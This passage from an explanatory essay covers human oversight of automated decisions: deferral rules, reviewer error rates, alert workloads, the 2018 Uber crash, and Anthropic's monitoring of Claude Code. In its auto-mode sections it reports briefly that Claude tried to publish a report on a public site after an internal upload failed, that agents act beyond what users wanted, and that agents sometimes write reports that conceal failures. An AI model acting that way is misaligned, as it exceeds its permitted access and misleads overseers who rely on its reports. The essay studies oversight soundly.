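Reviewers' error rates can change a lot within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of disease-free cases they correctly read as clear, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If the false override rate of the lender's reviewers rose by the same 11 points, from 5% to 16%, they would create slightly more errors in the marked files than they caught. The radiologists were reading mammograms in a workshop, so the size of the drop is not a reliable estimate for loan files. But a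 lender that measures its reviewers only at nine in the morning could badly misjudge their error rates at noon.

### From rejected characters to deferred cases

The mathematics of this choice began with character recognition, which Chow (1957) treated as a problem of statistical inference. Chow gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, so that a machine could leave a character unidentified when a guess was too risky. The resulting rule, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) formulates it, sets the penalty for an error at 1 and rejects a case if the probability of the most likely answer is no higher than 1 minus the penalty for rejection.

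*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and a rejection cost of 0.2. The classifier answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and otherwise rejects the case. A probability of 0.88 therefore leads to the same decision as 0.96. This suits the lender, which needs to know only whether a group of cases lies above or below its 11% threshold.

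Chow's rule includes a cost for rejection but leaves out the mistakes of whoever handles the case next. If the reviewer were perfect (H = 1 and F = 0), the lender's rule would reduce to Chow's, p > c/L, and the threshold would fall to 2%. The lender would then review everything, since even the unmarked recommendations are wrong 2.5% of the time, and would gain 2.50 euros on each unmarked file. With reviewers who catch 60% of errors and wrongly override 5% of correct recommendations, reviewing the unmarked files loses almost 27 euros on each.

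Researchers now call this approach classification with a reject option, or selective prediction. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains that the error-reject curve is a common way to display the performance of a model that may abstain. The lender's system looks good by this measure, because if it rejects the 2,000 uncertain cases, its error rate falls from 6% on all cases to 2.5% on those it keeps. But reviewers still have to decide the rejected cases. They get 240 of them wrong, or 12%, so the error rate for all applicants is 4.4%.

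It can be right for a model to abstain even when it has plenty of data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls this ambiguity rejection, and one of its causes is missing information. If the credit rules depend on whether a job is permanent and the system never receives that fact, two applications can have identical inputs but require different decisions. More examples without that fact won't help, but a reviewer who can ask for the contract might. Novelty rejection applies to a case unlike anything in the training data, such as an applicant with a new form of income.

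The difference affects how the lender should build its marking system. A filter that compares each application with the training data can catch novel cases before the model makes a prediction, but it will usually miss ambiguous ones. A filter based on the model's confidence can catch ambiguous cases, but Hendrickx and colleagues caution that it depends heavily on the quality of the confidence measure.

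### Training a system to predict when a person will do better

In learning to defer, the system hands a case to a person when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right about it. Mou and colleagues trace the approach to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018, and credit Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 work with the first training objective that provably leads to the best rule given enough data.

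This is the lender's rule with free reviews. A decision is correct with probability (1 − p)(1 − F) + pH after review, compared with 1 − p if nobody intervenes, so review changes accuracy by pH − (1 − p)F. It raises accuracy from 80% to 88% for the marked cases but lowers it from 97.5% to 94.1% for the unmarked ones.

To learn the rule, a system needs training cases for which it has both the right answer and the person's answer. In Mozannar and Sontag's method, the model has a score for each possible answer and another for handing the case over. Training raises the score of the right answer, and it also raises the handover score on cases the person got right, so the model can learn which cases the person handles well. Suppose the lender's system is equally unsure about self-employed applicants and applicants with foreign income, but its reviewers judge only the first group well. Referring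 cases by uncertainty would send the reviewers both groups, while a deferral system would send only the self-employed and decide the others itself. For applicants with foreign income, though, the lender might do better to request more documents than to accept a guess from either the system or a reviewer.

In the standard set-up for this research, the person decides in the model's place. In ordinary review, such as the lender's, the reviewer sees a recommendation first and may go along with it. A person's accuracy working alone is therefore a poor substitute for H and F.

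Most earlier methods also treat the person's accuracy as fixed. Mou and colleagues built a method that tracks changes in accuracy over time and tested it on pictures of ten kinds of object. They simulated three people, whose accuracy changed over time in the same way as that of three real annotators. Adding the person's past results to a standard deferral system raised the combined accuracy of person and AI from 90.4% to 93.7% for the first, from 91.5% to 93.7% for the second and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the third. When they replayed 200 actual answers from each annotator, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, the last of them too small to distinguish from chance. On chest X-rays, the system's score for separating findings from non-findings (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.792 to 0.836, but for that test they exaggerated the changes in the person's accuracy so that differences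 between the methods would show.

Most of the gain came from learning how accuracy usually changes over a session. The picture system lost at most 0.36 points when it had no feedback on whether the person's recent answers were right. A lender might therefore get much of the benefit by finding out when in a shift its reviewers become less accurate, without keeping a running score of each employee. Mou and colleagues warn that such scores could be used to monitor workers.

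In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) model a person whose accuracy depends on how many cases she has already handled. She improves during a short warm-up and then tires. Their system sets an upper and a lower limit on the share of cases it may send her. For example, to leave about 40% of the decisions to the AI, they keep the human share between 55% and 65%. Across four sets of images, the method generally outperformed earlier ones whatever share the AI decided. But the tests used only simulated people, whose mistakes depended on their workload and not on the difficulty of the image.

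When the reviewer is tired, both designs leave more cases to the model. This makes sense if the model's accuracy is known and stable, but if the model has developed a fault, human oversight shrinks while the fault is causing harm. Giving the reviewer a break or passing the case to a colleague avoids that problem but requires more staff. Mou and colleagues also note that a system that rarely hands over cases cannot detect when the reviewer has recovered.

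### Errors that never reach a reviewer

If the lender reviews only marked cases, even perfect reviewers cannot bring the monthly total below 200 errors, because they never see the unmarked files that contain those errors.

The number of errors that escape this way depends on calibration. If a confidence score is calibrated, recommendations given a 90% chance of being right turn out to be right 90% of the time. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer. The lender could set one threshold for approvals and another for refusals. If its system were overconfident only when refusing, the lender could then send more refusals to reviewers without sending more approvals.

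A model's calibration can differ sharply from one subject to another. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had two small language models answer each question 20 times and used the level of agreement as a confidence score. On two sets of mathematics problems, answers with more agreement were more likely to be right. On a set of medical exam questions, agreement was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A reviewer who saw only the cases with some disagreement would have missed those errors. Larger models may do better, but a lender cannot assume that a confidence score tested on one kind of loan works on another.

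Saketos and colleagues also simulated 100,000 questions to measure the effect of an unreliable agreement score. They calculated each policy's additional cost compared with an ideal policy that uses the model's true accuracy at every level of agreement. On the medical questions, a policy that took the agreement score at face value had 20 to 65 times the additional cost of their best learning method. On the mathematics problems, the same policy was often competitive.

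A system that learns its own reliability from reviews can also go wrong because it gets no information about whether the answers it accepts without review were right. If the first few reviews at some confidence level happen to find no errors, it may stop sending such cases for review and never correct an overestimate of its accuracy. Saketos and colleagues prevent this by using a pessimistic estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come in.

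If 20 reviews in a group find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, which is above the lender's threshold. The lender would need 27 reviews without an error to bring this upper limit below 11%. This rough calculation assumes that the reviewers find every error, as Saketos and colleagues assume of their experts. Reviewers who miss 40% of errors will make the system look better than it is.

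For this reason, it is worth checking a random sample of unmarked cases, even though this is a poor way to catch errors. Suppose two employees independently check 200 unmarked files a month and find five wrong recommendations. The lender can then be fairly confident that between about 1% and 6% of the unmarked recommendations are wrong, which is below the 11% threshold. If the error rate in the sample rose to 15%, the lender would have reason to stop trusting the mark. The sample also provides reliable labels for improving the system later.

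### When the queue is longer than the shift

At 15 minutes each, the lender's 2,000 reviews take 500 hours a month. An employee who spends six hours a day on reviews, 20 days a month, covers 120 of those hours, so the lender needs five employees. Reviewing all 10,000 applications would take 21 employees.

With four employees, the lender falls behind by 80 files a month. After six months, 480 files are waiting, and a newly marked one waits five working days for review. The manager can hire, accept the delay, or ask for faster reviews. To clear 2,000 files in the 480 hours available each month, the team would have to cut each review from 15 minutes to a little over 14. If one of the four then leaves, the remaining three have less than 11 minutes per file, and the assumed catch rate of 60% becomes doubtful.

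Two independent readings of the 200 files in the random sample take another 100 hours, bringing the total to 600, which is all the time five employees have. Applications arrive unevenly, so a team with no slack falls behind in a busy week and cannot work ahead in a quiet one. A sixth employee would reduce the load to 83% of capacity.

Research on deferral has only begun to account for such limits. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most of this research assumes one model and one person and learns the deferral rule from past decisions. The paper adds long-run capacity limits for each person or model to reflect availability, workload and staffing.

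Saketos and colleagues' system sends a question to an expert if the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of delaying other questions in the queue. For the lender, reviewing a marked file prevents 40 euros of losses on average and costs 10 euros, so it is worthwhile if the resulting delay to other applicants costs less than 30 euros.

A nearly full queue can lower the threshold sharply. In the main simulation, the penalty for a review is a quarter of the penalty for an error, and each waiting question adds 3% of the error penalty per round. The experts have a 35% chance of finishing a case in each round, and the queue has room for eight. When the queue is empty, the paper's formula for the last round gives a threshold of 69% accuracy, so the system refers any answer less likely than that to be right. With seven places taken, the threshold is 9%, so an answer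 with a 10% chance of being right would go out unreviewed.

That may minimise the total cost in the simulation, but it would be hard to defend to a loan applicant. Two people with identical applications could receive different scrutiny because one applied on a busy Monday, and more errors would go through when the office was busier. A lender that keeps its threshold at 11% all week has to vary something else, such as how many reviewers are on duty or how long marked applicants wait.

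## Supervising a system that acts by default

The lender's 8,000 unmarked recommendations take effect each month without anyone reading them first, because reading them all would cost more than it saved. The lender still needs a person "on the loop" who can step in. She works mainly from totals and alerts, and opens an individual file only when one of them warrants it.

### From an alert to a safe state

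The human-factors researcher Thomas Sheridan divided the supervision of automation into five tasks: planning the work, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the result. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies these tasks to present-day AI. Monitoring and intervening need a written protocol, because when an alert sounds, a supervisor who first has to find out what she is allowed to do may run out of time.

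The protocol first specifies what she watches. For the lender, this might be the share of applications refused, the share marked as uncertain and the number that arrive with data missing. Each measure needs a threshold that triggers an alert. Suppose the system normally refuses 30% of unmarked applicants and handles 400 of them on a working day. The daily share refused then varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. An alert set at 37%, three standard deviations above normal, would go off by chance about once in three years.

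That threshold would miss smaller faults. If a bad data feed raised refusals to 33%, the system would wrongly refuse 12 more people a day, and the daily alert would usually not go off. A weekly check on 2,000 cases could use a threshold of about 33% and would have an even chance of catching the fault, but by then those 60 people would have received their refusal letters.

The protocol also names who answers alerts on each shift, and what she may do without asking anyone.

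| Intervention | What the supervisor does | What happens to applications |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Blocks one decision before it goes out | The application waits for an employee |
| Correct | Replaces a decision or repairs a faulty input | The corrected decision goes out |
| Pause | Holds all decisions of one kind | They queue until someone finds the cause |
| Stop | Switches the system off | Employees decide every application |

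At the lender, it makes sense to let one person pause or stop the system but require two to restart it, because repeating the fault after a premature restart is worse than delaying some letters with an unnecessary pause. The same rule would be dangerous for a machine that people depend on from second to second, such as a car in fast traffic, where stopping can cause a crash.

When the lender stops the system, it also needs another way to handle the applications. It receives 500 each working day, and its five employees, at 15 minutes a file, can decide 120. After one week, 1,900 applicants are waiting, and the manager is under pressure to switch the system back on whether or not anyone has found the fault. Applications can safely wait for a few days at most, so the lender needs a plan for the second week, such as borrowing staff or deciding urgent loans first.

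Finally, the protocol has to specify what happens if nobody answers an alert. The lender could hold any decision under alert until the supervisor releases it, so those few decisions would no longer take effect by default.

### The time condition

Let *n* be the time the supervisor takes to notice a problem, *d* the time to decide what to do and *a* the time to do it. Let *T* be the time between the first detectable sign of the problem and the moment its effect becomes irreversible. She can prevent the effect only if

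*n* + *d* + *a* < *T*.

Suppose the lender waits 24 hours before sending each decision letter, which gives the supervisor a veto window. An alert arrives in the first hour. She opens it three hours later, spends an hour on the files and takes a minute to put the letters on hold, with about 19 hours left. But if the system decides at five o'clock on a Friday, the window closes on Saturday afternoon, when nobody is in the office. A window of one working day would avoid this.

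As the example suggests, lengthening *T* is often easier than making people faster. A bank can delay a transfer, and a software team can keep a copy of whatever a program deletes. Where the designer cannot add delay, the condition has to hold for slow responses as well as average ones, since the harm will come when the supervisor is looking elsewhere.

### The Uber test car in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The timeline below follows the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

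| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---:|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver would have her in view |
| About 2 | Full braking from here would still stop the car in time |
| 1.2 | The system registers an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert |
| About 1 | The operator looks up from her phone |
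| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the car begins to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking, so such a driver could have narrowly met the time condition. A driver relying on the alert could not have met it, because the alert came almost two seconds after the last chance to stop.

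Uber's engineers had built in the one-second delay because they feared false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If full permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the system did not apply it just to reduce the impact. The engineers had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. The design therefore relied on the operator to see the danger herself in an emergency.

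The operator had been streaming a television show and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and lack of protection against complacency as contributing causes. Two people had ridden in each car until about five months before the crash, when Uber gave both jobs to one operator, which let it run more cars. A camera recorded her, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, even though their infrequent checks had already caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year.

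When testing resumed that December, Uber put the second person back and installed a camera system that alerts the operator if she looks away for several seconds. Both changes shorten *n*. Uber also kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and let its own system brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. The car therefore no longer depended on the operator to act in the last second before a collision, when she could have done little.

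### Eighteen real alerts among 218

The fear of false alarms was reasonable. Suppose a system performs 10,000 actions a day, of which 20 are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones. The monitor catches 18 harmful actions, misses two, and raises about 200 false alerts. A supervisor who spends two minutes on each of the 218 alerts needs more than seven hours, and 11 out of 12 times she finds nothing wrong.

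The share of alerts that are real depends on the share of harmful actions *b*, the share of those that the monitor flags *s*, and the share of harmless actions that it flags *f*:

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Here that gives 0.0018 / (0.0018 + 0.01996), or 8%. Because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 499 to 1, the workload depends far more on *f* than on *s*. Cutting *f* from 2% to 0.5% would reduce the day's alerts to 68 and the work to little more than two hours. Raising *s* to 100% would catch the remaining two harmful actions but save no time.

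The supervisor makes mistakes too. At the rates assumed earlier for the lender's reviewers, she would stop 60% of the harmful actions that reach her and 5% of the harmless ones. Each day, she would prevent about 11 harmful actions, let through 7 that the monitor had flagged, and block 10 harmless ones. If 60 alerts arrive together, she reaches the last one after almost two hours, and that wait counts towards *n*.

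Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, faced this trade-off when it built a monitor for Claude Code, a program that writes and runs software for its users. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a fast filter flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. When a slower check re-examined the flagged actions, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. For every 10,000 ordinary actions, a reviewer would have 850 false alarms to handle with the filter alone and 40 with both checks.

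| Monitor | Harmful actions flagged | False alarms | Hours at two minutes per alert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The example above | 18 | 200 | 7.3 |
| Fast filter alone | 19 | 848 | 28.9 |
| Filter and second check | 17 | 40 | 1.9 |

The last monitor is the best for a single supervisor, although it misses the most. Anthropic had only 52 real cases to test it on, so its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

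### Approving an agent's actions one by one

Claude Code is an AI agent, a system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps. One instruction might lead it to read forty files, edit six, run the tests and upload the result. The user can approve each action, approve a plan, review the finished work or set limits in advance.

Requiring approval for each action ensures that nothing happens without consent, but users consent to nearly everything. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. These rates don't prove carelessness, because if only 20 actions in 10,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of them.

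But many users have also arranged not to be asked for permission. By June 2026, 49.5% of command-line Claude Code users had written a standing rule allowing certain commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person who approves an agent's actions is usually using it to do her own work. Each request interrupts her, and she may stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue.

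An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence than the approval rate. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in the session, but about 5% did when it came after 50 or more others. Anthropic's automated monitor blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

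Testers refused only six commands that the monitor had missed. Requiring both the monitor's approval and the tester's would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would also have interrupted people throughout the session. A person who saw only a few doubtful commands might do much better, but the experiment did not test this.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers whose own code could be deleted. Anthropic also sells the product and had a commercial reason to show that fewer interruptions were safe. Still, a gap of 75 points is hard to explain by the setting alone, and the decline within sessions is consistent with approval fatigue.

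### Approving the plan or checking the finished work

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single actions, according to Anthropic. A plan comes before the work starts, and users review one plan instead of a hundred actions. Some of the plan rejections must concern taste or efficiency, so the 39% figure does not show how many dangerous plans users catch.

Approving a plan also doesn't settle what the agent will do when a step fails. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but the monitor blocked the attempt. A reviewer would have had no reason to reject the original plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, a shortcut that fails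 in cases like this.

A user can instead let the agent finish, then review its work as a batch. This suits changes she can undo, such as edits to a file whose earlier versions she has kept. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classed only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, someone overseeing 10,000 actions could approve the 80 irreversible ones beforehand and check the rest in batches. But Claude did the classifying, often without seeing the system around the action, so a user would need to draw up her own list of irreversible actions.

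The batch reviewer should look at the files before reading the agent's summary. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents sometimes produce reports that conceal failures, and that developers tend to assume code is correct once it passes its tests.

Experienced users of Claude Code seem to move away from approving individual actions. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users (a turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it stops). Anthropic concludes that experienced users have shifted from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in.

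People's reasons for interrupting Claude have little to do with preventing harm. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Human involvement also doesn't increase where the work is hardest to check. Among agents that other companies had built on Claude, humans were involved in some form in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic observes that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

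### Limits set in advance

Baum and colleagues argue that agents need oversight that anticipates problems as well as people who react to them. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. She might as well write the replies herself if she has to approve each one, but if she only looks at monthly totals, she learns of the damage too late. Suppose the agent declines meetings whenever her calendar is full. Students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals fall on them, which she would never have agreed to. She could not have seen this pattern in any single reply, because each refusal is reasonable on its own.

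She should therefore write what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda beforehand. It sets out the agent's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, the values that should guide it in cases the rules don't cover, and when it must hand a decision to her. For example, the agent might have to ask her before declining a second request from the same student. Afterwards she reads the logs, finds what she left out, and revises the agenda for the next round.

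Claude Code's auto mode puts part of this into practice. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. More than twenty built-in rules forbid actions such as mass deletion or sending private data outside, and users can add their own. An automated monitor applies the rules to each action that could do real damage. If the monitor blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, the process ends instead, according to Anthropic.

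Some evidence from real use suggests that auto mode reduces harm. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is limited because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had less dangerous work, and because a model graded the harm.

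Limits set in advance cover only what someone foresaw. Uber's system had no provision for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to expect that. Uber did not find the gap in time, even though its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

A list of permitted actions, with everything else forbidden, blocks actions nobody thought of and works well for narrow tasks. The lender could allow an agent to request missing documents and do nothing else. For broader work, the list either stops the agent constantly or includes an item that permits almost anything. Many Claude Code users had allowed the programming language Python, and a Python program can do almost anything the user can. Auto mode therefore ignores rules this broad, though Anthropic concedes that its list of them is bound to be incomplete.

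Baum and colleagues would have the agent hand over when a case is new or uncertain. This helps only if the system detects that the case is new and then acts cautiously. Uber's car did detect uncertainty, repeatedly changing its classification of the woman between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. But the designers had programmed it to treat an unknown object as stationary, and to discard an object's past movements whenever the classification changed. A rule to slow down when the classification kept changing might have saved her, and the designers could have written it without foreseeing a woman with a bicycle.

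Limits that depend on interpretation introduce new errors. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the dangerous action but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it, so a longer list of dangers would not have prevented these misses. For instance, a user who asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change had not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

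Revising the limits after each round works well when the first failure does little harm. A researcher can apologise to a student and change the rule. If the first failure is a death or a leaked customer database, revising the limits can only prevent later harm. Baum and colleagues accept that people should not deploy a high-risk agent until they can make it follow its limits, inspect what it did and revise the limits in time.

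For actions that nobody can undo, this leaves either prohibiting them or requiring a person to approve each one. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users are more likely to read an approval request carefully if it is one of three that day than if it follows fifty others in the same hour.

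## How well reviewers catch errors by AI systems

The lender's calculations have so far assumed that reviewers override 60% of wrong recommendations and 5% of correct ones. Measured rates vary widely. In one experiment, people who checked figures supposedly extracted by an AI caught 82% of one kind of error and 31% of another. A reviewer's catch rate depends on how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones and on how sure she has to be before she overrides.

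### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists separate these two abilities with signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s and describes how people pick out faint signals from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI, with the system's errors as the signal.

The theory assumes that each file gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong the recommendation is. Wrong recommendations look worse on average, but some look fine, and some correct ones look odd. The simplest version of the theory describes these impressions with two bell curves of equal width, one for correct recommendations and one for wrong ones. The reviewer overrides a recommendation when her impression of how wrong it is passes a certain threshold.

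Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Her criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the point at which she overrides. Both can be calculated from her catch rate and false override rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a share into a distance from the centre of a bell curve. If H = 0.6 and F = 0.05, then z(H) is 0.25 and z(F) is −1.64, so d′ is about 1.9 and c is about 0.7.

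The reviewer's d′ of 1.9 means she tells wrong recommendations from correct ones fairly well. Given one of each at random, she would find the wrong one more suspicious about 91% of the time. If d′ were 0, she could not tell them apart. Her c of 0.7 means she leans towards approval and overrides a recommendation only when the evidence against it is fairly strong. A c of 0 would mean she leaned neither way.

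The table compares four reviewers on the lender's 2,000 marked files, of which 400 contain errors.

| Reviewer | H | F | d′ | c | Errors caught | Errors created | Errors remaining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| As assumed so far | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.7 | 240 | 80 | 240 |
| Same sensitivity, overrides more readily | 83% | 17% | 1.9 | 0 | 332 | 272 | 340 |
| Lower sensitivity | 60% | 30% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 240 | 480 | 640 |
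| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | – | – | 0 | 0 | 400 |

A manager who knew only these reviewers' catch rates would rank them wrongly. The reviewer with the highest catch rate leaves 100 more errors than the first reviewer, even though the first is no better at spotting errors. The reviewer with lower sensitivity has the same catch rate as the first but does more harm than someone who approves everything.

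*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out how the best criterion depends on the share of recommendations that are wrong (p), the reviewer's sensitivity (d′) and how bad each kind of reviewer's mistake is. If both kinds are equally bad, the best criterion is ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′. This gives 0.73 for the marked files, almost exactly the assumed reviewer's criterion, and 1.93 for the unmarked files, where only 2.5% of recommendations are wrong.

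With this stricter criterion and the same sensitivity, reviewers who read all 8,000 unmarked files would catch about 33 errors and create about 16. They would no longer create more errors than they caught, but the lender would be paying 80,000 euros for reviews that prevented about 8,500 euros of losses. (It is also doubtful that anyone could adjust her criterion this precisely.)

Overall accuracy does not show any of this. Across the lender's 10,000 applications, an employee who approves everything is right 94% of the time, while one who reads every file with H = 0.6 and F = 0.05 is right 92.9% of the time. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar objection to studies that report only accuracy and how often people agree with the AI. A change in how a system presents its advice can shift people's criterion without changing either figure.

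To measure H and F, the lender needs many cases with known answers. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 errors, her true catch rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Small tests also produce rates of exactly 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a standard correction that replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of trials. A reviewer who overrides none of 50 correct recommendations would then have an F of 1%.

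Unfairness is harder to measure because people disagree about what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues point out that anyone measuring how well people detect unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether a deployer's overseers would have to follow the provider's interpretation of fairness in hiring. It is difficult to prove that the system unduly influenced a reviewer when there is no agreed right answer. The lender's written credit rules define what counts as an error in its calculations, but the rules themselves could be unfair.

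### Accepting wrong advice and missing what the system missed

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. A radiologist makes an error of commission if she reports bleeding because the program wrongly flagged it, and an error of omission if she overlooks bleeding because the program flagged nothing. Most experiments test for errors of commission, since researchers can easily show people a wrong recommendation and count how many accept it.

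*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger. Participants had up to ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time.

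In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials with correct advice, where this mistake was impossible. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and AI knowledge. Even the public usually resisted bad advice. But participants had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the lender's employees see the recommendation first.

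Military training may not explain the difference, because the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, about what they would get by guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their answers. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but they had surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and they acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause.

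The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how reliable the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. The public's rates barely differed between the two descriptions, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure probably exaggerates people's distrust. The advice was correct in only about half the trials, so rejecting correct advice in 45% of all trials would mean rejecting nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include participants who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

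### Errors that require knowledge of the rules

For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues recruited 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them. Each participant checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong.

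Participants caught 82% of errors such as mistyped digits, and about 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong cell of the table, for example from another year. They caught only 31% of errors that broke one of the definitions they had been given, although the definitions were at the bottom of every screen.

Participants found it just as hard to recognise that an unusual answer was correct. Only 21% accepted one correct figure that depended on the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Since only three of the seven figures were correct, this one alone would put the false override rate at 26% or more. The lender's assumed rate of 5% may therefore be too low for cases that depend on a technical rule. An employee who can see that an income figure does not match a payslip may still misjudge whether the system should have counted a bonus.

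Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones, so errors did not generally slow them down. A manager could not have told from the timing alone who had noticed a problem.

Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer wrong figures than the others, but also fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. Beck and colleagues take the drop in corrections as evidence that people avoid extra work. The requirement seems to have made people more reluctant to reject figures without making them any worse at recognising errors. Reviewers at a lender that requires a long form for every override could become reluctant in the same way.

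Participants who saw three wrong figures at the start were not clearly better at catching later errors than those who saw three correct ones. Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate 10% did not clearly improve performance either. People who had expressed more scepticism about AI in an earlier survey caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although fewer than half the participants had taken the survey.

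### Advice that discriminates

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to repay. The researchers used the results to build systems that predicted how well an applicant would do. The "generic" systems used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, while the "fair" ones used neither.

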